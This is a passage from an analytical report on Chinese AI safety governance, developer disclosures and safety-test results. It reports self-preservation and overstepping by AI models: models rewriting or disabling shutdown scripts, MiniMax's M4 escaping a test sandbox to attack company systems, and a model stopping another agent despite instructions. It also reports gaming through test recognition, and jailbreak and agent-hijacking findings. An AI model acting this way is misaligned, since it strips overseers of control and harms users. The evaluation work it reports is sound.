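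In these texts, "controllable" can mean that humans can control a technology or that foreign governments can't cut off China's supply of it. Xi used the second sense when he addressed the Politburo in April 2025 and called for "independent and controllable" chips and basic software. A search of Chinese speeches for "controllable AI" will therefore turn up many passages about supply chains rather than rogue machines. The July sentence is better evidence because it specifies that humans should be in control, though it leaves open Lee's question about which humans.

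A good deal of the speech also suggested limits to Xi's concern about catastrophic risk. He compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, and he urged countries to oppose those who stretch the idea of national security and put their own security above everyone else's. The second remark was surely aimed at American export controls. He said that measures against loss of control must be perfected in good time, but he did not say that AI development should wait for them.

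### Who has the power to act

SCSP's judgement that the people most worried about frontier risk have little authority is partly right. Scholars at Tsinghua and scientists in Shanghai can't stop a company from training a model. But the CAC, which is behind the framework, can keep any chatbot off the Chinese market. According to the CAC's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), its own data and technology centre helped to write the document, along with the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, other research institutes and companies. Geopolitechs argues that the CAC uses TC260 and the yearly updates to keep its influence over AI policy. The CAC has put loss of control on its list of dangers but has not used its power over the market to address it.

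The AI+ plan, by contrast, aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products, welfare and government, including policing and disaster response. It sets numerical adoption targets with deadlines, and the safety framework has nothing comparable. An official who misses an adoption target will be identified when results are reported, while one who ignores loss of control will probably not be held to account unless there is a disaster. Wider adoption also increases the damage a misbehaving agent could do, because more offices and factories will have handed tasks to agents.

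People on the "speed" side of the government also see the need for safety. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, wrote in January 2026 that the plan had set off a "flywheel" in which innovation and adoption drive each other, and that this would last only with a "safety core". It admitted that defences were still exploratory and that AI systems were becoming harder to test.

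Adoption also conflicts less with frontier safety than it seems to. The plan is mainly about getting people to use AI, and a country could put existing models in every office while strictly limiting the training of stronger ones. Adoption targets make it harder to delay deploying an AI agent in a provincial tax office, but they are a weaker reason to refuse a safety test for the few companies that train frontier models.

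### Real concern or diplomatic language

The best evidence that the concern is real is its detail. TC260 described disabled shutdown scripts and models that fail tests on purpose, while a government that only wanted to sound responsible could have stopped at "human control". It also listed weaknesses of open-source models, namely that others can remove their safeguards and that developers can't repair every copy after release. This is awkward for China because open release is a large part of how Chinese companies compete. The Party also has a selfish reason to fear AI that nobody can control. But if officials are this worried, it is hard to see why they have imposed so few duties. The CAC already makes companies vet their training data, and it could also make the largest developers test whether their models resist shutdown.

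China's language on catastrophic risk can be read as diplomacy aimed at a foreign audience. TC260 wrote the framework to carry out a Chinese foreign policy initiative, and the English translation takes up more than half of the published document. The text promotes the international organisation that China founded and lists American export controls among the risks to AI safety. On this reading, Beijing wants to look like the responsible power while its companies catch up, which would explain why the strongest language is in the least binding documents. But this doesn't explain the guidelines on agents, which Chinese developers have to read and foreigners mostly don't, or why a CAC official would tell a domestic television audience that the country's testing falls short.

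A third explanation fits both sets of facts better. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as "a powerful but governable technology". Officials who believe this can study loss of control seriously and still feel no urgency, because they expect to notice the danger in time and be able to stop it. They would write careful guidance, watch what goes wrong in American laboratories, and wait for an incident in China before making binding rules. This approach is reasonable if they are right about how much warning they will get, but the framework's own passage on cyberattacks that come without warning is a reason to doubt it.

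## What Chinese developers publish and commit to on safety

Chinese developers publish much less about frontier safety than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the developer claim holds when they are compared with the leading Western companies. It doesn't hold for Western companies in general, because two Chinese developers scored above Elon Musk's xAI and France's Mistral in a July 2026 comparison. Several Chinese companies also became more open between August and December 2026, although outsiders still can't verify much of what they promised.

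### The SemiAnalysis count

The most quoted figure on this subject comes from SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm. In October 2026 it published a count of safety disclosures by nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. Its researchers reviewed 857 models that these companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and looked for published safety results that they could match to a specific model. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report, gives the findings:

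- 31 releases, or 3.6%, had such a result.
- Nine of those 31, or 1.1% of all releases, had one at or before launch.
- 813 releases, or about 95%, had no safety disclosure that the researchers could find.

Presumably, the developers of the remaining 13 releases had published something about safety, but no test result that the researchers could tie to a particular model.

For 22 of the 31, the results came out only after people could use the model. The delay matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are released. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and published safety findings on it in Nature that September. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) says that no major AI company had previously published peer-reviewed research on the safety risks of its own models. The disclosure was unusually open, but anyone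 who wanted to misuse R1 had already had eight months to download it.

Some press accounts misstated the findings. Thorbecke wrote that only 3.6% of releases were "accompanied by" a published safety report. The researchers counted test results, which can be much less than a report, and 1.1% of releases had one at launch. SecurityLab, a Russian cybersecurity site, gave the figure of nine correctly but overstated the problem in its headline, which said that China had thrown out its safety rules to beat Silicon Valley. SemiAnalysis counted what companies published, and a company can follow every Chinese rule without publishing a safety result. The mandatory content tests for public chatbots, for example, go to the regulator.

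The larger problem is that SemiAnalysis reviewed only Chinese companies. Without a count of Western releases by the same method, the 3.6% figure shows how little Chinese companies disclose but not how far they are behind anyone else. The 857 releases work out at about 95 per company, so most of them can't be flagship models, yet the count gives a small variant the same weight as a company's most powerful system. The Western share might be lower than readers expect, because Google and Meta have also released many small models, probably including plenty without safety results of their own. The period also begins in 2021, before system cards were common anywhere. A fairer test would compare only Chinese and American flagships by whether they had safety results on the day of launch.

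### What silence proves

A company that publishes nothing on safety may still have tested its models. DeepSeek reportedly has, though the scope and timing of its evaluation remain unknown. Chang and Hsiao suggest in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* that Beijing's caution about AI risks leads companies to keep such information confidential. If so, a company's silence is weaker evidence of indifference in China than it would be in California, where the law requires the largest developers to publish.

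Private tests can do some good. If DeepSeek found that a model gave useful help with a pathogen, it could retrain the model without telling anyone. But outsiders can't know whether the testers covered biology, how hard they tried to draw out dangerous abilities, or what the company did about a bad result. An American official deciding whether to accept a slowdown couldn't rely on such a test, and neither could a hospital deciding whether to run the model. The 813 silent releases don't prove that Chinese developers ignore safety, but secret tests can't show that they take it seriously.

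An outside body could check the models instead of their developers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, invited Chinese companies to register their models for safety evaluations in June and July 2026. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports that the academy planned to issue certificates and publicise the results. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that the academy previously released full findings from security assessments of 15 open-source coding models made by Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu.

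There is a limit to what foreigners can learn from such a certificate, though. By the academy's own account, as summarised by Concordia AI, foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

### How the AI Safety Index grades Chinese and Western companies

The best source for comparing both sides is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute is an American non-profit, co-founded by Max Tegmark, that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, from public documents and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies against absolute standards, deciding for themselves how to weigh the indicators. The institute averaged their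 grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

The 37 indicators fall into six domains:

- **Risk assessment** covers tests for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders can test a model before release.
- **Current harms** covers scores on safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents and military use.
- **Safety frameworks** covers published plans that say which risks a company will measure and what it will do about them.
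- **Existential safety** covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- **Governance** covers a company's legal structure and its protection for whistleblowers.
- **Information sharing** covers openness about models, incidents and lobbying.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
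|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI (US) | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind (US/UK) | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta (US) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Zhipu (China) | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI (US) | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
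| DeepSeek (China) | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The top three companies average 2.32, the three Chinese companies 0.74, and the Western companies outside the top three (Meta, xAI and Mistral) 0.77. The largest gap is between the top three and everyone else, and nationality explains little of the difference among the remaining companies. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), also found most of the industry far behind the strongest performers on basic transparency and governance. Zhipu and DeepSeek both got a D in that edition, and their scores fell over the following half-year.

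All three Chinese companies received failing grades for risk assessment, where reviewers found little or nothing to grade. None had published a safety framework. The panel thought their ratings largely reflected China's regulatory environment, and one reviewer called leaving existential safety to government guidance "complete passivity". Because there is no binding test for loss of control, a company that waits for orders from the CAC can keep building more capable models without testing for that risk.

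One objection is that an index of disclosure rewards companies that write for an English-speaking audience and join Western schemes. The information sharing category gives this some support, since five of its ten indicators measure whether a company took part in a particular scheme: the G7's reporting process, the European Union's code of practice, the commitments made at a summit in Seoul, the institute's own survey, and a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The Chinese industry's own pledge isn't on the list. A company could also lose marks on the superintelligence statement simply because it disagrees with the institute's politics.

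Zhipu and Alibaba got a D in information sharing and an F in risk assessment, so information sharing isn't the main reason for the Chinese companies' poor results. The Future of Life Institute also gave the reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation for each domain, and one of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. Mistral came last although it publishes in English, and translation can't explain a missing safety framework. Zhipu answered the survey, as did Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, while Alibaba and DeepSeek had the chance to answer but didn't.

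More seriously, the institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice at any company in the index, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. A Chinese laboratory that ran careful tests but kept them private would therefore get the same F as one that ran none.

A C is also a low standard to fall short of. Reviewers noted that no company had run trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and that almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold.

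### The pledges at Seoul and at home

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish frameworks for assessing and managing severe risks by February 2025. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) reports that an accountability tracker found no evidence by that deadline that Zhipu had carried out any of the commitments' five main parts. Zhipu still highlighted its signature in its prospectus when it prepared to sell shares to the public at the end of 2025. Mistral, a French signatory, had also published no framework by June 2026, so the promise has been broken outside China too.

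Far more Chinese companies, 17 in all, signed the domestic pledge of December 2024. They promised to set up safety teams, have testers attack their models to find weaknesses, be more open about what the models can do and support research on frontier safety. These promises are close to those of Western companies, whatever each signatory understood by *anquan*. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu all signed, but 18 months later none of them had published a framework. One of the index's reviewers dismissed safety commitments of this kind as "generic and used only as a reference".

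Neither pledge has a penalty for breaking it, and neither does the accord that American companies signed at the White House in September 2026. So far, companies have differed in what they did afterwards. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published frameworks by mid-2026, so critics can cite a company's own rules when they criticise it. Critics could not do this with any Chinese developer in the index until December.

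### DeepSeek's policy on systemic risk

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek posted a summary of its systemic risk policy on its website. The company had failed four of the index's six domains in July. Its earlier disclosures dealt more with ordinary use. In one document, DeepSeek explained how it trains its models and promised to protect users' "right to know and control". Chow reports in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* that the document, published while Beijing was tightening oversight, also warned of invented answers and abuse.

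The new policy is about catastrophe. As Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes it, DeepSeek will assess four risks:

1. **Cyberattacks**, which AI makes possible for people who lack the skills to carry them out alone.
2. **Chemical and biological risks**, including help with designing and developing weapons.
3. **Harmful manipulation**, in which AI uses persuasion or deception to change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.
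4. **Loss of control**, in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

DeepSeek plans to test what models can do, what they tend to do and whether its countermeasures work, according to Ifeng's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). It separates abilities from tendencies because a model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to do so presents a different danger from one that deceives them unprompted.

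DeepSeek also assesses the release of open weights separately from services on its website or through its programming interface. On its own servers, it can put filters around a model and monitor how people use it. The weights don't include those filters, so DeepSeek's testers must examine any model intended for open release without them, which is roughly how a criminal would run it.

The policy then sorts each model into one of three tiers by comparing it with other companies' models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that the policy sets the tier separately for each risk, so a model could be in the top tier for hacking and the bottom tier for biology.

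| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Matches or beats the strongest open-weight model, but is below the frontier | Analysis against the company's red lines, countermeasures, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Matches or beats the frontier models | Committee approval, and a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

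If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can hold back the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability.

The tiers presumably rest on the idea that a model adds little danger if criminals can already download a better one. That is sensible for a single release, but it means the standard loosens whenever another developer releases a stronger open-weight model. Suppose the strongest open-weight model solves 60% of the tasks in a hacking test and the best closed model solves 80%. A new DeepSeek model that solves 70% is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If Moonshot then releases the weights of a model that solves 75%, the DeepSeek model falls to L1 without having become any safer. If every developer used this rule, each release would make the next one easier, and criminals could get steadily more capable models without any company breaking its own rule.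 A fixed limit, such as a ban on releasing any model that can break into hospital networks unaided, wouldn't weaken in this way. DeepSeek's red lines might provide such a limit, depending on what they prohibit.

American companies' commitments have a similar weakness. The index's reviewers complained that Anthropic had replaced its promise to pause unilaterally with one that depends on what competitors do, and that OpenAI had given itself similar flexibility. DeepSeek's strictest tier, L3, may also rarely apply, because Chinese models trail the American frontier on most tests and L3 covers only models that have caught up in at least one of the four areas.

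DeepSeek's obligations under the policy are mostly procedural. It has to run the tests, analyse the results, keep a record and, for L2 and L3, get approval. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the ethics committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. The people who judge a release work for the company that wants to make it, so they would have to overrule their colleagues to refuse it. Liu doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

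Once DeepSeek releases a model's weights, outsiders can compare its abilities with those of other models and work out which tier it belonged in. They can't see the safety margin, because the company keeps that record internally. A mistake discovered after release also can't be undone. The tiers don't cover a model that DeepSeek uses only in-house to build the next one, although loss of control could begin there.

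DeepSeek may have written its policy partly with European law in mind. The policy uses the European Union's term "systemic risk", and its four risks nearly match those named in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU can request documents from companies that offer powerful models in Europe, so its regulators might eventually see more than the public does.

The best evidence that a policy binds a company is a case in which the company followed it to its own disadvantage. DeepSeek's policy is too new for there to be such a case. Liu lists two recent American examples. OpenAI said in November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards.

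### From Zhipu's staged release to MiniMax's M4

Before DeepSeek published its policy, other Chinese companies, starting with Zhipu, had begun to change how they release their strongest models. In a letter to staff on 11 July 2026, Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie promised to spend about 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. On 14 August the company announced that it would release GLM-5.3 in stages because the model was good at finding flaws in software. Zhipu said it had already found nearly 2,500 real flaws, and it set up a public ledger showing which it had disclosed.

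Under the plan, paying users of Zhipu's coding products got the model first. Selected security partners would then test it under controlled conditions, after which Zhipu would widen access through its API and finally release the weights. On its own servers, Zhipu used a classifier and a monitor of the model's reasoning to block attacks. For the downloadable version, it relied on training the model to refuse harmful requests.

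Inferential Gap, a newsletter on AI in China, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had staged a release explicitly for safety. It also found two weaknesses in Zhipu's plan. Users can cheaply remove a model's refusals by suppressing the internal patterns that produce them, and Zhipu didn't say whether it would test a version altered in this way. The company's blog post also set the release of the weights for two weeks after launch, which left little time to act on bad results. Inferential Gap supports encouraging Chinese companies that take safety seriously, but still judges that they lag behind the top American laboratories.

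Tang's promise of money is harder to assess than the release. He did not state the period it covers, and the letter also justified heavy research spending to investors after a volatile week for the company's shares. Zhipu's ambitions also conflict with the promise. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that the company wants its next model to be "fully self-training". AI that takes over its own development is one of the two dangers that led Amodei to call for a slowdown.

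Thorbecke reports that other companies also took steps in the autumn. Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model that matched an Anthropic system from June on the UK AI Security Institute's tests. If the institute tested the reduced version, the model kept much of its ability. Alibaba added new guardrails to its latest flagship and kept the stronger version closed. This avoids the irreversible step of releasing that version openly, but a closed model is also easier to charge for, and American companies routinely keep their best models closed.

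Tencent did the most to close the gap in disclosure by publishing an 81-page system card for Hy4. The card included independent evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. SemiAnalysis had looked for documents like this and seldom found them, and other researchers can now dispute the card's claims. DeepSeek's outside test of whether V4 Pro could escape human control had a similar purpose but was narrower. Both developers chose to have the tests done, as American developers also do.

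MiniMax disclosed the most alarming findings, which Ma (2026) reports in the Global Times article *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*. While testing and training M4, the company found that the model could break modern cryptographic schemes that nobody was publicly known to have broken. The model could also chain software flaws together to escape an isolated test environment and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. The company strengthened its defences as a result.

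MiniMax then restricted some of these abilities in the public version. Global Times has an interest in presenting this as proof of Chinese responsibility, and a company that calls its product dangerous is also advertising how powerful it is. Still, a developer that cared only about appearances could have left out the attack on its own systems. MiniMax said it would offer the restricted abilities separately to a limited number of "compliant domestic research institutions". That keeps the abilities from ordinary criminals, but foreign companies whose software M4 can break have to rely on MiniMax or one of those institutions to warn them.

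## How Chinese models behave in safety tests

People can usually get help with harmful tasks more easily from Chinese models than from the leading American ones, and on this point the tests support the developer claim. The gap was very wide in September 2025 but looked narrower by July 2026, at least for Zhipu. Part of it comes from how Chinese companies release their models rather than how they train them. On loss of control, testers have seen worrying behaviour in models from both countries and have little basis for ranking them.

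### What the US government found

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, the later R1-0528, and V3.1 on 30 September 2025. It compared them with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

In one test, CAISI sent the models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of them, while the American models responded to 8%.

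CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants malicious instructions in an email, website or file that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. The victim is the agent's user, who may only have asked it to sort an inbox. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials.

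R1-0528 was far stricter about politics. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking two months later, it called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had examined. So a model could follow the Party's line closely and still help almost anyone who used a well-known trick, as one would expect if developers worked hardest on what the CAC checks.

CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking covered capability, censorship and how widely people had adopted the model, and the one that CAISI (2026) published on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May covered capability and cost. Neither measured malicious requests or hijacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, returned to both subjects, and the results for Zhipu's model were mixed:

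- GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.
- It never refused any of ten tasks that asked it to turn a known software flaw into a working attack.
- It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones.
- None of the public hijacking attacks worked on it.
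- When an automated system kept inventing new hijacking attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 appeared to hold out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

The first two results suggest that Zhipu trained the model to refuse people who state a bad purpose, but not people who give it the task without stating a purpose. Refusing the second kind of request isn't always right, since security researchers write such attacks to prove that a flaw is real. In the biology test, CAISI scored how often and in how much detail a model answered, but did not check whether the answers were correct.

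CAISI ran its most recent published test of a Chinese model jointly with the British institute. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (23 July 2026) reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks or carry them out on a simulated network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes take this as a sign that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directs it and gives it initial access.

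The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards for this exercise to measure the models' full abilities. The comparison therefore shows that Kimi K3 was worse at hacking, but not whether the public versions of the American models would have refused to hack.

Private testers have found similar abilities in a later model, GLM-5.3, whose weights Zhipu released in stages. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that Irregular, an AI security research firm, tested the model on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions.

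CAISI is not a neutral tester. Trump's AI Action Plan instructs it to evaluate "adversary" AI, and when it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI also keeps some of its test questions private, so outsiders can't repeat every measurement. But it credited GLM-5.2 with resisting attacks that had worked on other models, a finding it would probably have left out if it were producing propaganda. Britain's institute put its name to the Kimi K3 results, and Chinese testers have also found that DeepSeek's safeguards fail under attack. The numbers are probably sound, and the greater risk of bias is in the choice of what to compare.

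### What a downloaded model leaves behind

A downloaded model comes without the filters on its developer's servers, and users can remove its trained refusals. An open-weight model can therefore look worse in a test than a closed model trained equally well.

Suppose a company in Hangzhou and one in San Francisco train identical models that refuse 60 of 100 harmful requests. Each company adds the same filter to its online service, which blocks 30 of the remaining 40, so users of either service get harmful help 10 times in 100. The Hangzhou company then releases its model's weights. A tester who downloads them and runs the model without the filter gets harmful help 40 times in 100. If he compares that result with the San Francisco company's online service, the Chinese model looks four times as dangerous, although both companies did the same safety work. If he also removes the trained refusals,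 the figure could approach 100.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 had much the same design. CAISI ran the American models with their filters on, as the public gets them, and the Chinese models from downloaded weights without added filters. It discloses this in an appendix and warns that tests of the companies' own services might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI also ran the model weights itself in the 2025 evaluation.

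The figure for downloaded weights is the right one for judging the danger to everyone else, because a criminal will choose the unfiltered copy. It even understates that danger, since CAISI left the trained refusals in place. But someone who uses Zhipu's own app may be better protected than CAISI's results suggest. As evidence for the claim about developers, the figure combines how well a company trained its model with its decision to release the weights.

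The 2025 evaluation included a Western open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, which can help separate the effect of open release from that of weaker safety training. TechRepublic reports that the American models complied with 5 to 12% of the harmful requests. If that range includes gpt-oss, OpenAI had trained a downloadable model to resist public jailbreaks far better than DeepSeek had, and open release can't explain most of the gap. This is the best evidence that DeepSeek's training was weaker in 2025, but it rests on a single Western open-weight model. The American models in CAISI's 2026 safeguard tests were all closed.

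Another way around the problem is to test a Chinese company's own service. Staff of the China Media Project did this in their small jailbreak test of DeepSeek's website, where the company's filters were presumably running. The chatbot gave them instructions for making drugs, explosives and a biological weapon, as did Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The jailbreak was about three years old. OpenAI had long since blocked it, and closed the testers' accounts after a single attempt. The testers didn't use a fixed set of questions or count failures, so their test can't show how often the filters fail, but it does show that filters on a Chinese service could fail badly in late 2025.

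Nobody can take back released weights, but UK AISI also sees advantages in openness, including safety research that needs access to the weights. Independent testers benefit too. CAISI, for example, could examine GLM-5.2 closely without asking Zhipu for permission.

### DeepSeek's models and the shutdown script

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) tests the model with and without extra guardrails and compares it with its April predecessor, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the guardrails, the DeepSeek model rewrote the script meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant cases. The guardrails reduced that to 12%, but anyone who downloads the model has to supply their own.

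The results on misuse follow the same pattern. When Concordia's testers kept adapting their jailbreaks to the model's replies, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails restored 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain on biology, and made the model at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. Concordia also found that the model could help people find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Its dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models in every area tested.

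DeepSeek commissioned and paid for this work, which is a reason for caution. Concordia says that it agreed the fee in advance and that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. But a firm that earns part of its income from consulting for developers has an interest in being hired again. METR, an American evaluator, avoids this problem because it is funded by foundations and individuals, not the companies it tests, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports another tie between DeepSeek and Concordia: DeepSeek's new risk policy refers to red lines from a framework that Concordia wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Still, Concordia listed the 40% figure among its key findings, even though it embarrassed DeepSeek.

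A second Chinese group got a very similar result with a different DeepSeek model. Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash-1017. Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that when the model was warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the rate dropped to 2%.

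That drop suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its task rather than to survive for its own sake. Fangcun agrees, writing that the model's "drive to finish the job can still override caution". This is only partly reassuring, because a clear instruction doesn't always work. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory after Fangcun had told it not to interfere. An agent in an office may also run for days under instructions that never mention shutdown.

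Both groups found the newer DeepSeek models safer than earlier ones. Neither result shows that DeepSeek is worse than American developers at keeping models under control, because Concordia's key findings include no shutdown rate for GPT-5.6 Sol and Fangcun's figures are for DeepSeek's models. Concordia did find one weakness particular to DeepSeek, whose model was clearly more likely than the other three to try to persuade people on harmful topics. Two of those three were also Chinese, so nationality doesn't explain the difference.

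*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) does cover both countries. It gives each model a combined score based on whether it has motives its makers didn't intend, can do harm and evades monitoring. The scores run from 0.06 to 0.17, below the level that might enable loss of control, according to the study. Among the most capable models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a more capable model doesn't necessarily score higher. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and MiniMax-M2.5 got similar scores for very different reasons, so even Chinese models that score alike may need different precautions.

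Thorbecke describes a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University that tested five leading open-weight models. It found that the basic components of losing human control are already present and can be measured. The finding doesn't rank China against America.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has a longer-running series of risk reports. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reached version 1.5 in February. An earlier edition covered seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and collusion between models. For each area, the laboratory tries to set a yellow line for a concrete threat scenario and a red line for an unacceptable outcome. Like the technical papers that Tse cites, the series is better evidence about Chinese scientists than about Chinese companies.

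### When a model recognises the test

Concordia urges caution about its shutdown result because the model often showed signs of knowing that it was in a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never noticing an evaluation to nearly matching American models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) identifies the tester as Neo Research and lists models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

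Models show awareness of being tested much more often when the test looks artificial. According to 新智元, DeepSeek's model showed this awareness in 77 to 95% of Fangcun's tests when the safety conflict was obvious, and in 25 to 67% when Fangcun disguised the task as ordinary engineering or research. Apollo Research audited OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and found that it voiced suspicion of being tested in 41.1% of samples, up from 27.7% for its predecessor. The tests differ too much to determine which country's models show this awareness more often.

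This could distort the results in either direction. A model that suspects a test may behave better, in which case the true shutdown figure is worse than 40%. Or it may treat the scenario as a game in which nothing matters, and behave worse. In three cases Anthropic's Claude reached the real systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic said Claude had mistaken what it first encountered for part of the simulation.

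This also casts some doubt on the progress that testers reported in 2026. Fangcun found that DeepSeek's newer model did better in blackmail scenarios, but several models mentioned that they might be in a test in almost every run of Agentic Misalignment, an evaluation built around such scenarios. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model recognizing the test. This is less of a problem for the misuse results, because working instructions for an attack are just as useful to a criminal even if the model suspected a test when it wrote them.

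*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews such experiments more broadly. It finds emerging evidence that models deceive strategically and exploit flaws in how they are graded, but it considers the evidence on situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances, highly contested. The review attributes the weakness of the evidence to immature testing and warns against concluding that the risk is low.

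### What a score says about effort and intent

The misuse tests are good evidence about safeguards because they directly measure what a user can get from a model. DeepSeek's safeguards were poor in 2025 and still weakened badly under determined attack in late 2026. Zhipu's were better by July 2026 but still let through more than those of American models did.

Test results are much weaker evidence of how hard a company tried than of how its model behaves. A developer can spend heavily on safety training and still get poor results because it does the training badly or has fewer chips and specialists than OpenAI. It can also get good results with little safety work of its own. If a Chinese company trains its model on the outputs of an American one, as Amodei complains some do, the new model may learn to refuse the same requests. GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking makes complete indifference at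 Zhipu unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the company wanted to prevent a catastrophe or to sell agents that businesses could trust.

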